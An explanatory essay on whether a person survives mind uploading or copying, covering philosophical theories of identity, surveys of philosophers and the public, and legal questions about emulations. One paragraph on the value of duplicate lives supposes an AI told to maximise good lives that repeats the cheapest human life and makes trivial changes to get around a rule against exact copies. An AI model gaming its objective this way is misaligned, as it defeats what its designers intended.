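Oxford Uehiro's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* makes the same point about a dying patient who uploads, comparing him to an embryo that splits into identical twins, as about one in 200 early embryos does. The twins are two separate individuals, so they can't both be the original embryo. Neither has the better claim to be it, yet nobody grieves for the embryo.

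Twinning is fission in the strict sense, with two equally good successors. Ruth's case is asymmetric because the original has kept Ruth's body. Several of the theories below depend on whether keeping the body matters.

### A second Guy Fawkes

In the 1950s Bernard Williams used duplication to argue against psychological theories of identity. He imagined a man named Charles who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes, the Gunpowder Plotter, and whose reports fit everything historians know. If the same thing happened to Charles's brother Robert, they couldn't both be Fawkes, since Fawkes would then be in two places at once. Nothing favours either brother, so neither is Fawkes. Williams concluded that even without Robert, Charles would only be very like Fawkes, not the same person, because his connection to the dead man is the same either way.

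The technicians could have started two emulations on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning the one they did start isn't Ruth. There is one person on Monday. From Tuesday there are two, Ruth and a newcomer who believes she is Ruth. After Friday only the newcomer is left. So Ruth should fear Friday as much as she would have without the scan.

Williams also had an argument about fear, which Parfit (1984) retells in *Reasons and Persons*. A surgeon tells a prisoner that he will soon cause him great pain. While the pain lasts, the surgeon will wipe the prisoner's memories, then give him Napoleon's memories, then give him Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems to give the prisoner a reason to stop fearing the pain. If he still has reason to fear what happens to his living brain after its memories and character are replaced, the original person can't take much comfort in a machine that has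 her memories.

The duplication argument runs into trouble because brains can divide too. In the standard example of fission, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Real patients have lived on with one hemisphere, and nobody considers them new people. If the mere possibility of a rival defeated a claim to identity, those patients would be new people, because surgeons might one day be able to keep the other half alive. Williams replied that bodies are different, since anyone who traced a body's whole path would discover the split. But a complete log of Ruth's file would also show how many emulations technicians had started from it.

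### The closest continuer

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argued that a later person is you if she continues you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. Only rivals who actually exist count, and if two people tie, neither is you. His example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis scattered. Suppose three of its twenty members reached Istanbul and went on meeting there, thinking the others dead. They would have a good claim to be the Vienna Circle. But if nine others had been meeting in America all along, the Istanbul group would be an offshoot.

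From Tuesday to Thursday the original is Ruth and the emulation is somebody else, since the original has the body and, unlike the emulation, remembers Monday evening. It is less clear what happens when the original dies. The emulation is then the closest remaining continuer of Monday's Ruth, so it might seem to become her. But in that case the person who had been running on the computer since Tuesday would cease to exist because a woman in a hospital had a heart attack, and someone else would take over the same program without interruption.

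A less strange version of the theory traces Ruth from day to day. The emulation came from Monday's scan, so it doesn't continue the woman who was alive on Thursday, and Ruth dies on Friday. Another version compares whole futures. An emulation with decades ahead of it would probably count as a better continuation of Ruth than a woman with four days left, which would mean that the patient in hospital on Wednesday was not Ruth. The day-by-day version is the most believable of the three, and it implies that Ruth should fear dying on Friday.

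Critics of this view complain that survival shouldn't depend on what happens to someone else. If the scan had destroyed Ruth's brain, a single emulation started on Tuesday would be Ruth. But if a technician in another building started a second one from the same file at the same moment, there would be a tie, and Ruth would be dead, even though the first emulation would be no different.

Parfit (2007), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, thinks this complaint is misplaced, because whether someone is an only child also depends on other people. That is a fair point about identity, but few people would give up much to remain an only child. If a stranger in another building can take away Ruth's identity without affecting her thoughts, her body or her plans, it is hard to see why she should value that identity as much as her life.

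### The man who stayed on Earth

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a traveller who uses a teletransporter to go to Mars. The machine destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell. The signal takes three minutes to reach Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter, including the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. After several years of these journeys, he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that the new scanner leaves the traveller intact, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within a few days.

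Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case, and it is almost the same as Ruth's. The replica tries to console the dying man: he loves the man's wife, will look after the children, and can finish the book. Parfit agrees that they are two people, since when one pinches himself the other feels nothing. So he would count people as Williams does: one on Monday, two from Tuesday, and after Friday only the emulation, which is not Ruth. But he disagrees with Williams about what this means for Friday, because he considers the dying man's prospect "about as good as ordinary survival."

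Parfit's case for this begins with a spectrum of imaginary operations in which surgeons replace some of your cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at thirty. The operations range from doing nothing to destroying you and building a replica of Garbo, which is plainly not you. In the middle cases, the person who wakes up has some of your memories and some of Garbo's. If every such person must either be you or not be you, then somewhere in the range a few cells determine whether you live or die, and nobody could ever find out which cells. Parfit finds it easier to believe that in the middle cases there is no answer to whether the person is you, and that someone who knew which cells and memories had carried over would know everything there was to know.

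Parfit calls this view reductionism. It holds that a person's continued existence consists in physical and psychological connections, with no further fact behind them. He accepts that there could have been evidence for a further fact. A Japanese woman might have remembered burying a bronze bracelet in a past life as a Celtic warrior, and archaeologists might have dug it up where she said. If enough people had memories like that, we would have reason to believe in souls that carry them. But we have no such evidence, and our own sense of continuity doesn't count as evidence either. The traveller thinks "Snow is falling" just before he presses the button. The replica's first thought is "So it must be cold", and he is sure he has just had both thoughts, although he had only the second.

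If there is no further fact about identity, a man who would survive with only one half of his brain can hardly die in fission because the other half survives as well. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, quotes Parfit on this point: "Two does not equal zero". In 1984 Parfit thought it best to say that the man is neither of the resulting people, while Parfit (1993) describes the man's identity in such a case as indeterminate. On either view, the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so what matters is psychological continuity rather than identity.

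Using memory to decide identity may be circular. Only Ruth can remember Ruth's childhood, so we can't decide whether the emulation remembers it without first deciding whether the emulation is Ruth. Parfit replaces memory with "quasi-memory", an apparent memory that depends in the right way on an experience that someone had. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Venice, but she then seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower there. Paul saw the lightning and kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane has learned what the flash looked like to Paul without having to think that she is Paul. The emulation certainly quasi-remembers Ruth's childhood, and it has far more quasi-memories than Jane does.

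Ruth's emulation is continuous with the woman who lay down in the scanner on Monday, but it knows nothing of what the original did in her last four days. Parfit compares this with taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the half-hour before sleep. Someone who has taken one and is still awake will never remember what they are thinking now, but they don't believe they are about to die. The comparison works well for a gap of a few days, but it would work badly if the original lived another forty years, because the emulation would then continue someone she had long ceased to be. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit says that direct psychological connections hold to different degrees even within an ordinary life. If so, an emulation should offer less comfort the longer the gap between the scan and the death.

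Critics can reply that a woman with three days to live obviously has something to fear, so a theory that denies it must be false. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) admits that he finds his own conclusion hard to believe. His belief in the further fact returns when he forgets the arguments, and reviewing them numbs his concern for a while. He also points out that if dying and leaving a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than dying and leaving a replica.

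His argument is strongest for symmetrical fission, where nobody is left behind. For Ruth, it is more convincing before the scan than after it. On Monday morning, everything she cares about in her future will go on. By Thursday, the original has had conversations, and perhaps reconciled with a sister, and nobody will quasi-remember any of it. The original will also feel the pain of the heart attack.

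### Two people all along

David Lewis agreed with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters, but he also wanted to keep the ordinary belief that identity is what matters. He thought of a person as a whole life spread out in time and made up of short-lived stages. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares Lewis's account of fission to two roads that share their first stretch and then fork. On this account, there were already two people on Monday morning, and they had shared every stage up to then. The argument against calling both survivors Ruth is therefore mistaken, because it depends on counting "Ruth on Monday" as one person.

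Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, discusses a case very close to Ruth's, taken from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. An insurance scheme records its clients' minds from time to time, and if one dies in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis places the fission at the moment of recording. In Ruth's case, then, the two people part on Monday when the scanner runs. One goes home in the body and dies on Friday. The other is interrupted until the computer starts on Tuesday, and then lives on.

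Parfit asked whether this reconciles the two beliefs. The person who dies on Friday can be called Short, and the other Long. Short's stage on Monday morning is psychologically continuous with stages next year, so by Lewis's standard Short has what matters in survival. But those later stages belong to Long. Parfit asked, "But isn't this the wrong person?" Lewis could show that identity matters to Short only if the future stages were Short's.

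Lewis answered that a shared stage has a single thought on behalf of both its owners, so it can't want Short to live without wanting the same for Long. The closest it can come to an ordinary wish to survive is a plural wish, either the weak wish that at least one of us survives or the strong wish that all of us do. Lewis thinks the weak wish is closer to what people want. The strong wish goes unfulfilled for both Short and Long, since they share it, even though Long clearly gets what matters. He adds that anyone who would be fairly satisfied with the insurance scheme already has the weak wish.

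This answers Parfit's question for Monday morning, but it can't reassure Short on Wednesday. By then she and Long share nothing, so she can wish in the singular that she herself should live, and on Friday that wish will be frustrated. Lewis doesn't discuss this moment, but his account implies that Ruth can be calm before the scan and that Short has every reason to be afraid afterwards.

Another objection is that this view makes the number of people in the scanner on Monday depend on what technicians do on Tuesday. Parfit compares the view to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Lewis softened it by saying that for most purposes we count people who share all their stages up to now as one. Theodore Sider, in *All the World's a Stage*, avoids the problem by identifying a person with a single stage, so that what she was and will be depends on her relations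 to other stages. Baber (2024) develops this approach for names. There is one person before the split and two afterwards, each of whom *was* that person, and the question of how many there were all along has no answer. This fits how most people would talk about Ruth, but it doesn't change the outlook for the woman in the hospital on Wednesday, when no later stage has the right relation to her.

### Every branch is Ruth

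Some defenders of uploading say that both survivors continue the same person. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, calls this branching psychological identity and lists Michael Cerullo among its supporters. The view avoids the contradiction of two separate survivors being identical to each other by giving up the assumption that personal identity works like identity in mathematics. Wiley treats it as a one-way relation from a later person back to an earlier one. The original and the emulation can each truthfully say "I was Ruth" without being each other, much as two daughters can have the same mother. Cerullo's rough threshold is that a branch continues the earlier person if it has at least half of that person's psychological structure, a figure he bases on patients who live with half a brain.

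To argue for this, Wiley first objects to how people describe nondestructive uploading. They say that "you" will get up from the scanner still in your old body, while a copy wakes up elsewhere. But calling the one in the old body "you" assumes the answer. He then tries to show that what each one experiences can't settle the question. The emulation could wake up in a virtual room that looks exactly like the laboratory, while the original wears a headset that suddenly shows her somewhere new. The original would then feel as if she had been teleported, and the emulation would notice no change.

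This shows that neither of them can tell from experience alone which one she is, though there may still be a fact about it. A woman who wakes up on Tuesday in a room like that urgently needs to know which one she is, because one of the two has a fatal heart condition. The technicians can tell her, and their answer will be about which body is hers.

Wiley also compares minds to symphonies, which are abstract like the novels in Goldwater's suggestion. On this view, two emulations in exactly the same state are two instances of one person, and they become two people when their states diverge. The comparison has the same difficulty with change and action as Goldwater's suggestion.

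On the branching view, there is one person on Monday, and from Tuesday there are two, both of whom were Ruth. Only one of them is left after Friday, and it is still just as true that she was Ruth. Wiley thinks it makes no sense to ask who Ruth *will* be, and that Ruth should instead ask whether anyone in the future will look back on being her.

By that test, Monday's Ruth does well but the original on Thursday does not, because nobody on Saturday will remember being her on Thursday. Wiley accepts that nondestructive uploading leaves one branch disappointed, and he advises people who mind this to choose destructive uploading. Cerullo gives similar advice, since destroying the brain avoids creating a branch that is bound to die. This is odd advice to give the original on Wednesday, because it implies that dying during the scan would have been better than living the two days since.

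The main objection to the branching view is that fear concerns the future. Ruth has to decide on Monday whether to go through with the scan, and she wants to know what will happen to her. Even if she is told that the question is badly formed, she still has to decide. Wiley's suggestion that she consider how future people will feel about her is helpful, but Parfit would tell her roughly the same thing without calling both the original and the copy Ruth. Still, the theories agree on more than their authors suggest. On every theory except Parfit's, the original has good reason to fear Friday once the scan is over, and even Parfit could find that belief hard to give up.

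### Deleted, stored and merged copies

How quickly two copies diverge depends more on what happens to them than on how much time passes. Kent imagines emulations that are deterministic, cut off from the outside world and supplied with the same list of random numbers. They would live their entire lives without ever differing. If one copy's camera showed a different view, the two would differ at once. The difference would be tiny at first, a few minutes of experience against decades of shared memory, and there is no obvious point at which it would become large enough to matter.

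Suppose technicians start a second emulation of Ruth by mistake and delete it ten minutes later, while the first keeps running. On Williams's view, someone has died after living for ten minutes, falsely believing she had lived much longer. On Lewis's view, the person who died was as old as Ruth and shared all but the last ten minutes of her life with somebody who is still alive. On Parfit's view, the case is like the sleeping pill, and the deletion destroys ten minutes of memory.

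Parfit's description has one advantage for software. If a host restores an emulation from a backup made ten minutes earlier, most people would say that the emulation has lost ten minutes. But the host could get the same result by deleting the running emulation and starting a copy from the backup, which sounds like killing one person and creating another. The computer may do the same thing in both cases, so anyone who thinks only one of them is a death must base the distinction on something outside the computer. That is hard to justify when the gap is short. When the gap is twenty years, "memory loss" is a poor description of what is lost, and Parfit's view that psychological connections come in degrees explains why. Whichever description is right, a copy that has run for ten minutes can object to being deleted, which bears on what its host owes it.

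A scan that nobody has run raises the separate question of whether a person can survive a break in brain activity. In *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, Wiley (2019) argues that they can. Neurons stop signalling at around 21°C, yet doctors have revived people who drowned in icy water and cooled to about 13°C. Nobody treats them as new people. If Wiley is right, the gap between Monday and Tuesday doesn't prevent the emulation from being Ruth.

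It doesn't follow that the file is Ruth on Monday night. A chilled brain is still the organ that did her thinking, and warming it starts that organ again, whereas the file is a record from which technicians could build something that thinks. On Lewis's account, a person-stage walks, talks and has beliefs, and a file does none of these things. That is why he describes the person who comes back from a recording as interrupted in time, not as spending the interval on a disk.

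*Identity and the Copying of Minds* (Pruss, 2006) gives another reason for doubt. Suppose two people's brains happen to be in exactly the same state, and a company scans and destroys both. Its compression software detects that the files are identical and saves space by keeping only one, with a note that there should be two. If each file was a person, deleting one killed somebody. If neither was, it is still unclear whether technicians could bring both people back from the remaining file and the note, and which would be which.

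Merging is harder still. Lewis's account can handle it, since roads can join as well as fork, but Parfit gave fusion "little more than a glance" because it raised so many doubts. Suppose that on Friday morning technicians scan the original again and add her last four days to the emulation. The result would remember two Wednesdays, one in hospital and one on a computer. If psychological continuity is what matters, this would greatly benefit the original, because someone would now remember her Thursday. But the memories of both would have to affect each other and what the resulting person does, and nobody knows how to combine two sets of memories in one network.

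Pruss also describes a machine that only appears to merge people. It reads two brains bit by bit and writes the result into a third, destroying the originals in the process. Where the two bits agree, it writes that bit. Where they differ, it opens a sealed envelope containing a letter that says which brain to follow. The letter therefore seems to determine who survives. But if the two brains are exactly alike, the machine never opens the envelope, and the psychological theorist still has to say that an unread letter determines which of the two people wakes up.

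Pruss says he isn't entirely convinced by his own arguments. This argument is a problem for people who think that survival requires identity and that identity is psychological. Parfit can say that both people have what matters in the one who wakes up. Pruss replies that the survivor matches one of them only by coincidence, because the machine would have ignored that person's brain wherever the two brains differed. He adds that a condemned man would take little comfort in learning that his exact double on another planet would be spared.

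### What a duplicate life is worth

If two copies never diverge, it is also unclear whether running both does more good than running one. Kent imagines Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old whose brain is undamaged. Technicians can scan her and give her a full and happy emulated life in a sealed virtual world. They can run that same life many times, or scan the same number of different patients and run each life once. Repeating Alice's life would probably be cheaper, because it takes only one scan. Nobody outside will observe any of these lives, and no run of Alice will know about the others.

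If every happy life adds the same value, the cheaper option is better. Kent describes two intuitions against this. "Replication futility" is the view that a second identical run adds nothing, because the universe already contains Alice's life. "Replication inferiority" is the view that it adds something, but less than a different person's life would. This weaker view may appeal partly because it seems unfair to give one patient a thousand lives and let the others die. Kent sees little reason to care whether the runs happen side by side or one after another.

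Futility has a good argument behind it. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it may not matter how many times the processing happens. It also isn't clear how to count those times, because an engineer could think of every wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side, and then describe the machine as two computers running the same program. If this description doesn't double the number of people, perhaps adding a separate machine doesn't either.

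The argument is much less attractive when the life is bad. If repeating a happy life adds nothing, then repeating a life of torture should add nothing either, but few people would accept that running it a million times does no more harm than running it once. Kent doesn't choose between the two intuitions. He finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people, and says that if someone promised him an extra year of life, he would be at best slightly more grateful to hear that the year would run twice.

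Whatever is true of identical copies should be nearly true of very similar ones. If repeating Alice's life exactly adds no value, changing the shade of a few pixels in one run could hardly add a whole new life's worth. Kent thinks this could matter in practice. An artificial intelligence instructed to create as many good lives as possible might find the human life that takes the fewest resources to run and repeat it everywhere. If its designers told it that exact repeats don't count, it would make trivial changes to each one.

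To prevent that, they would need a measure of how different two lives are. Kent worries that someone could use such a measure to argue that the members of an unpopular group are so alike that their lives are worth less. He suggests that any sensible measure should treat every pair of people now alive as infinitely different. That would protect them, but it wouldn't settle how to value two emulations of Ruth that technicians started a minute apart.

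## What do philosophers and the public believe about survival and copying?

Arguments about uploading often rely on what people supposedly find obvious. Locke expected his readers to agree that the prince was now in the cobbler's body, and Williams expected them to fear pain that would come after they lost their memories. Surveys can check whether people react this way. They also show how people use the concept of a person and how a bank or a court might react to an emulation, but they can't settle who survives, since a majority can be wrong about that.

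### What philosophers think

In October 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take an online survey, and 1,785 completed it. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that 27.5% accepted or leaned towards the view that someone whose brain is "replaced by digital emulation" survives, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, and 18.4% gave some other answer.

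The uploading question was compulsory for a randomly chosen sixth of respondents, and everyone else saw it only if they volunteered for extra questions. Enthusiasts among the volunteers don't seem to have distorted the result. When the total includes people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic, 24.7% of the compulsory group chose survival, against 25.0% of everyone who saw the question. The low response rate is harder to correct for. Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields were more likely than other philosophers to take part, and men were more likely than women, but adjusting for both differences barely changed the figures.

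Respondents had to guess at details that matter a great deal in the arguments about survival. Some may have imagined surgeons replacing the brain over eight years, and others a scanner destroying it in an afternoon. Chalmers is much more confident that a person would survive the first than the second. Some may have assumed that the emulation would be conscious, while others may have called uploading death because they doubted it. Parfit thought that leaving a replica could be about as good as surviving, so his followers had no obvious answer to choose. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about copies.

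They also asked about a teletransporter like Parfit's, and opinion was more evenly divided, with 35.2% answering survival and 40.1% death. The traveller arrives with a new biological brain, so someone who doubts that computers can be conscious could step into the teletransporter and still refuse to be uploaded. The correlations fit this explanation. Believing that people survive uploading correlated at 0.65 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) with believing that they survive teletransportation, and at 0.36 with both the psychological view of identity and a willingness to attribute consciousness to AI systems.

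Philosophers' theories of identity are therefore only fairly loosely linked to their verdicts on particular cases. The psychological view was the most popular theory, with 43.7% support, compared with 19.1% for the biological view and 14.9% for the further-fact view, yet far fewer philosophers thought that people survive uploading. These answers may be consistent, because Weber's "narrow" version of the psychological view also requires a person's mental hardware to survive. The published list of the strongest correlations, which stops at 0.35, includes none between a theory of identity and answers about the teletransporter, so any such correlation is presumably weaker than that.

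The teletransporter question also appeared in a 2009 survey, but the headline figures for the two years aren't comparable, because the 2009 survey covered only 99 mostly leading departments and its totals included people who skipped the question. In 2009, 36.2% chose survival and 31.1% chose death. When Bourget and Chalmers counted the 2020 answers in the same way and kept to similar departments, 36.0% chose survival and 34.3% chose death. The share choosing death therefore rose by about three points, compared with nine in the headline figures. Among philosophers who answered in both years, the share choosing survival fell from 39.5% to 35.9%. No such comparison is possible for uploading, because the 2009 survey didn't ask about it.

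Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that these numbers are a guide to the truth, since it isn't clear that philosophers converge on it. But given these numbers, neither side can present its view as the settled opinion of the profession.

### What people in brain preservation think

People who work on preserving brains for future revival give nearly the opposite answer. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of the 46 researchers, clinicians, administrators and funders they had invited from the field. They asked whether a whole-brain emulation of the respondents themselves, carried out as well as possible, would revive them with "continuity of experience". Sixteen (73%) thought it would, of whom thirteen mostly or fully expected it and three leaned that way. Five (23%) leaned towards or held the opposite view, and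 one was unsure.

With so few respondents, three people changing their minds would move the result by 14 points. McKenzie and colleagues also recruited respondents through conference speakers and professional contacts, and they warn that practitioners are likely to be optimistic about their own field. People who think an emulation would only be a copy have less reason to spend a career on preserving brains. But even among cryonicists, who favour freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, only about half thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, according to a 2023 survey they cite.

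One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while one of a sceptic would be distressed to find itself running on a computer. If so, a survey of emulations would mostly measure what their originals believed before the scan.

### Do ordinary judgements contradict each other?

Philosophers have a reason to distrust everyone's reactions to these cases, including their own. Readers tend to think that Williams's prisoner will still feel the pain after losing his memories, but that someone whose psychology moves to a new body goes with it. Together, these reactions imply that psychological continuity is both necessary and unnecessary for survival. People's judgements may therefore come from the way the story is told.

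Earlier experiments appeared to confirm the contradiction, but only weakly. In one by Nichols and Bruno, people rated a patient's survival from 0 to 9. The average rating was 5.95 when the patient's psychology was preserved and 4.09 when it was lost, both close to the middle of the scale.

Latham and colleagues ran a fuller test in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*. Each participant read one of eight versions of a story about themselves. In some versions, doctors moved their brain and everything in it to an identical new body and destroyed the old one. In others, doctors wiped their brain to stop an infection. The versions also differed in whether the procedure worked and whether painful injections followed. Participants then said whether they would survive. In the versions with injections, they instead said whether they would feel the pain, and the researchers counted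 a "yes" as survival.

In all eight versions, most people said that they survived. Fewer said so when a failed transplant lost all their memories, at least when there were no injections. In a second experiment, some participants were told that no stream of consciousness would connect them to the person who woke up, and most of them still said that they would survive. Replacing the doctors with scientists who had no interest in keeping anyone alive made no difference. When the person who woke up was given a new name, fewer people said that they survived in one version, where the brain-wiping procedure failed, but 62.5% of those who read about the new name still said that they were that person.

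Latham and colleagues conclude that people aren't contradicting themselves and show no sign of a general bias. People may think survival requires very little, such as the continuation of a bare soul that can outlast both memories and body. They may also have several concepts of a person, with separate ones for bare survival, responsibility and keeping track of people in everyday life.

In these results, people avoid the contradiction only because they say yes to almost everything. A simpler explanation is that "Do you survive the procedure?" is what people ask about hospital patients, and the patient in these stories is alive at the end. The stories also call the person who wakes up "you", the habit Wiley objected to in descriptions of uploading. Each person read only one story, so the experiment couldn't detect whether individuals contradicted themselves. The analysis also excluded about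 half of those who started (784 of 1,517 in the first experiment and 1,202 of 2,311 in the second) because they left questions unanswered or failed comprehension checks. The results are good evidence that Williams misjudged how most people would react, but weak evidence that their reactions are reliable.

### Who disapproves of uploading

Whether people approve of uploading is a separate question from whether they think anyone survives it. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies with 952 participants: 268 Americans online, two groups of 160 and 221 visitors to a Finnish public library, and 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations. Participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one's function to a computer. When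 they finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated his behaviour, including whether it should be illegal.

People who cared about purity, especially chastity and decency, condemned the scientist more in all four studies. Science fiction fans approved of him more. People who scored high on sexual disgust condemned him more in both studies that measured it, but disgust at germs and dirt made no difference. Religious Americans were also more critical, whereas in Finland the effect of religion disappeared once the researchers took moral attitudes into account. In the last and largest study, purity, sexual disgust and science fiction together explained only 9% of the variation in people's answers, so most of the disagreement has some other source.

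In the first library study, it made no detectable difference whether the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, though with about 40 people reading each version, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. In the second, it made no detectable difference whether his heart stopped or kept beating after his brain had shut down. People who were more anxious about death approved of him more, and Laakasuo and colleagues infer that readers saw uploading as a way of extending life rather than as dying. They also report more approval among people who condemn suicide. However, they say that high scores on their suicide scale indicate acceptance of suicide, which would reverse that finding. The association also disappeared once they controlled for moral attitudes.

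The story limits what these studies can show about survival, because readers learn that the scientist wakes up in the computer and don't have to decide whether he is dead and a copy has woken up in his place. Their answers are more useful for predicting who might support a ban. If the pattern holds, opposition would come mostly from people who find uploading impure, and philosophical arguments about identity might do little to change their minds.

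More recently, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, tried to get people to think about uploading for longer. They built a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the bleak video game *Soma*, and 128 people spent an average of 71 minutes on it. Before they started, 31% said they were very or extremely aware of mind uploading, and their attitudes were slightly favourable overall. Just over half wanted a physical body after uploading, and living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. Participants saw staying in touch with loved ones as the main benefit and worried that the technology would widen the gap between the privileged and everyone else.

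Thornton and colleagues say that attitudes have become more favourable over the last few years and that more people would upload if their body were dying. Their sample of 128 is small for measuring a trend in public opinion. People might also choose to upload when dying without believing that they would survive, as Gäb recommends.

### Do debts follow the mind or the body?

A more practical way to study beliefs about identity is to ask whether someone still owes their debts after a major change. In the first study in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023), 289 Americans read about a patient with a bank loan and a speeding ticket who had part of their brain replaced after a head injury. Some participants read that the patient had forgotten how to swim, and others that the patient had lost all moral conscience. Participants thought that losing a conscience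 changed the patient far more, but this made no difference to their judgments about the debts. Overall, 87% said the patient still owed the loan and 92% the fine. When people call someone "a different person", they often seem to mean that the same person has changed greatly (a loss of qualitative identity), not that the original person is gone (a loss of numerical identity).

The next experiments separated mind from body. In one version, Jane borrows $2,000 and then crashes into Anne's car, and surgeons save both women by swapping their brains. Three hundred people decided how much the bank should take from each woman's account. Other versions replaced the loan with a promise to charity or a tax penalty. Among participants who didn't cancel the obligation, half took all the money from the account that Protzko and colleagues matched to Jane's body, and 21% took it all from the account matched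 to her mind.

A flaw in the question weakens this apparently strong support for the body view. The account matched to Jane's body is the one Jane held before the operation. Someone who thinks Jane is now in Anne's body could still think that Jane's old account is hers and that the bank should use it to repay her loan. The researchers would have counted that person as following the body, even though they were following the mind.

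A larger study avoided this problem, at least for prison, by asking about the two patients directly. Protzko and colleagues recruited 1,500 people to match the adult population of the United States. In this version John has cheated on his taxes and faces a $2,000 fine and 20 months in prison when he and Adam crash and surgeons swap their brains. To check that people understood that memories move with the brain, the researchers asked who would know John's PIN and remember his spouse's birthday. The 77% who got both right gave these answers to the first question they saw:

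| Right or obligation | Entirely the person with the original mind | Entirely the person with the original body |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the fine | 35% | 26% |
| Serving the prison sentence | 41% | 11% |
| Use of the car | 25% | 13% |
| Sleeping with the spouse | 26% | 21% |

Many of the others divided the right or obligation between the two, even the prison sentence. Support for the mind was highest on the question about prison, perhaps because it seems especially unfair to lock up someone who doesn't remember the crime. No answer won a majority on any question.

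In a third study, of 1,500 people, these answers seemed to be related to people's other beliefs. People who believed in hidden essences (for example, that a violent criminal's heart could make a transplant recipient more violent) were less likely to say that obligations go with the mind. People who thought of mind and body as separate were also more likely to say that the fine goes with the body. Protzko and colleagues suggest that such people think something besides the brain stays behind in the body. If so, some of them might also doubt that a brain scan could capture the person.

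The last study compared 679 members of the public with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers, whose work involves keeping track of obligations. The professionals were more likely to make John's old body pay the fine and fulfil his employment contract, even with Adam's brain inside it. They were also more likely to say that John was in the room with his old body (40% compared with 32%). Protzko and colleagues think the professionals may prefer the body because it is easy to identify and makes obligations easier to enforce. These differences can't show that the professionals understand identity better than the public does.

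Brain swaps differ from uploading because each patient still has one living body and one brain. After nondestructive uploading, a banker who assigns debts by body would leave them all with the original. After destructive uploading, no living body would remain, so the banker would need another way to decide who owes the money.

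## Would the law treat an emulation as a person?

The banker would probably ask a lawyer, who would have to rely on rules that judges and legislators made for other cases. No emulation exists, so no court has decided whether one is a person. The closest American statutes are recent, and their sponsors were thinking about chatbots, rivers and orangutans.

Suppose Helen, a retired teacher with a fatal illness, arranges for destructive uploading. She has a husband, two adult children and a house. Five years after the scan, a company starts running her emulation, which remembers choosing the house and wants it back. To settle who owns the house, a judge would have to decide whether the emulation is Helen, even though philosophers can leave that question open.

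### Is Helen dead?

Most US states have adopted some version of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from the early 1980s. Under the Act, a person is dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of their entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. Slicing up Helen's brain would meet both tests. The technicians would probably wait for a doctor to declare her dead before starting, since killing a patient can be homicide even at the patient's request.

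Once Helen is legally dead, her marriage ends, her pension stops and her estate passes to her heirs. By the time the emulation asks for her house, her children may have sold it to strangers.

In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, the lawyer and entrepreneur Rothblatt (2012) argues that someone like Helen may never have died. She defines death as the irreversible end of all brain function. If a file preserved Helen's "upper brain functions", such as consciousness, and a machine later restarted them, their end wasn't irreversible. People with mechanical hearts are alive, so Rothblatt asks why people with mechanical brains shouldn't be. On this view, officials could cancel Helen's death certificate.

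The comparison with hearts doesn't help much, because the Act refers to the brain but not to the heart. A patient whose blood moves through a pump still has circulation and is therefore alive, but Helen no longer has a brain. The bigger difficulty is that meeting either of the Act's two tests is enough to make someone legally dead. Even if a judge agreed that the emulation had resumed Helen's brain functions, she would still be dead because her circulation and breathing stopped for good. Legislators would have to change the definition before Rothblatt's argument could succeed.

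A patient who chose gradual uploading would be in a much better legal position. While surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, his heart keeps beating and he keeps talking, so no doctor has a reason to declare him dead. If the law held that silicon circuits can't perform functions "of the brain", it would have to count Dave as dead even though he could still walk and talk. He would face Helen's problem only if his body died while a computer went on running his mind.

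In 2008 Rothblatt hosted a meeting in Florida on the law of "futuristic persons", much of it about people whose bodies are frozen after death. Anissimov (2008), in *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons*, reports that one speaker, Lori Rhodes, proposed two kinds of death certificate, one for irreversible and one for reversible cessation of life. Rhodes had also drafted a certificate of revival by altering her daughter's birth certificate. The Social Security Administration would add a B to a preserved person's number to put it on hold, and an R to restore it on revival.

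A doctor filling in such a form for Helen couldn't know whether anyone would ever run her scan. If heirs had to wait to find out, those of someone preserved today would wait about a century, based on the neuroscientists' median forecast of 2125. If they inherited immediately, cancelling the certificate later could call into question every sale and remarriage that had depended on it.

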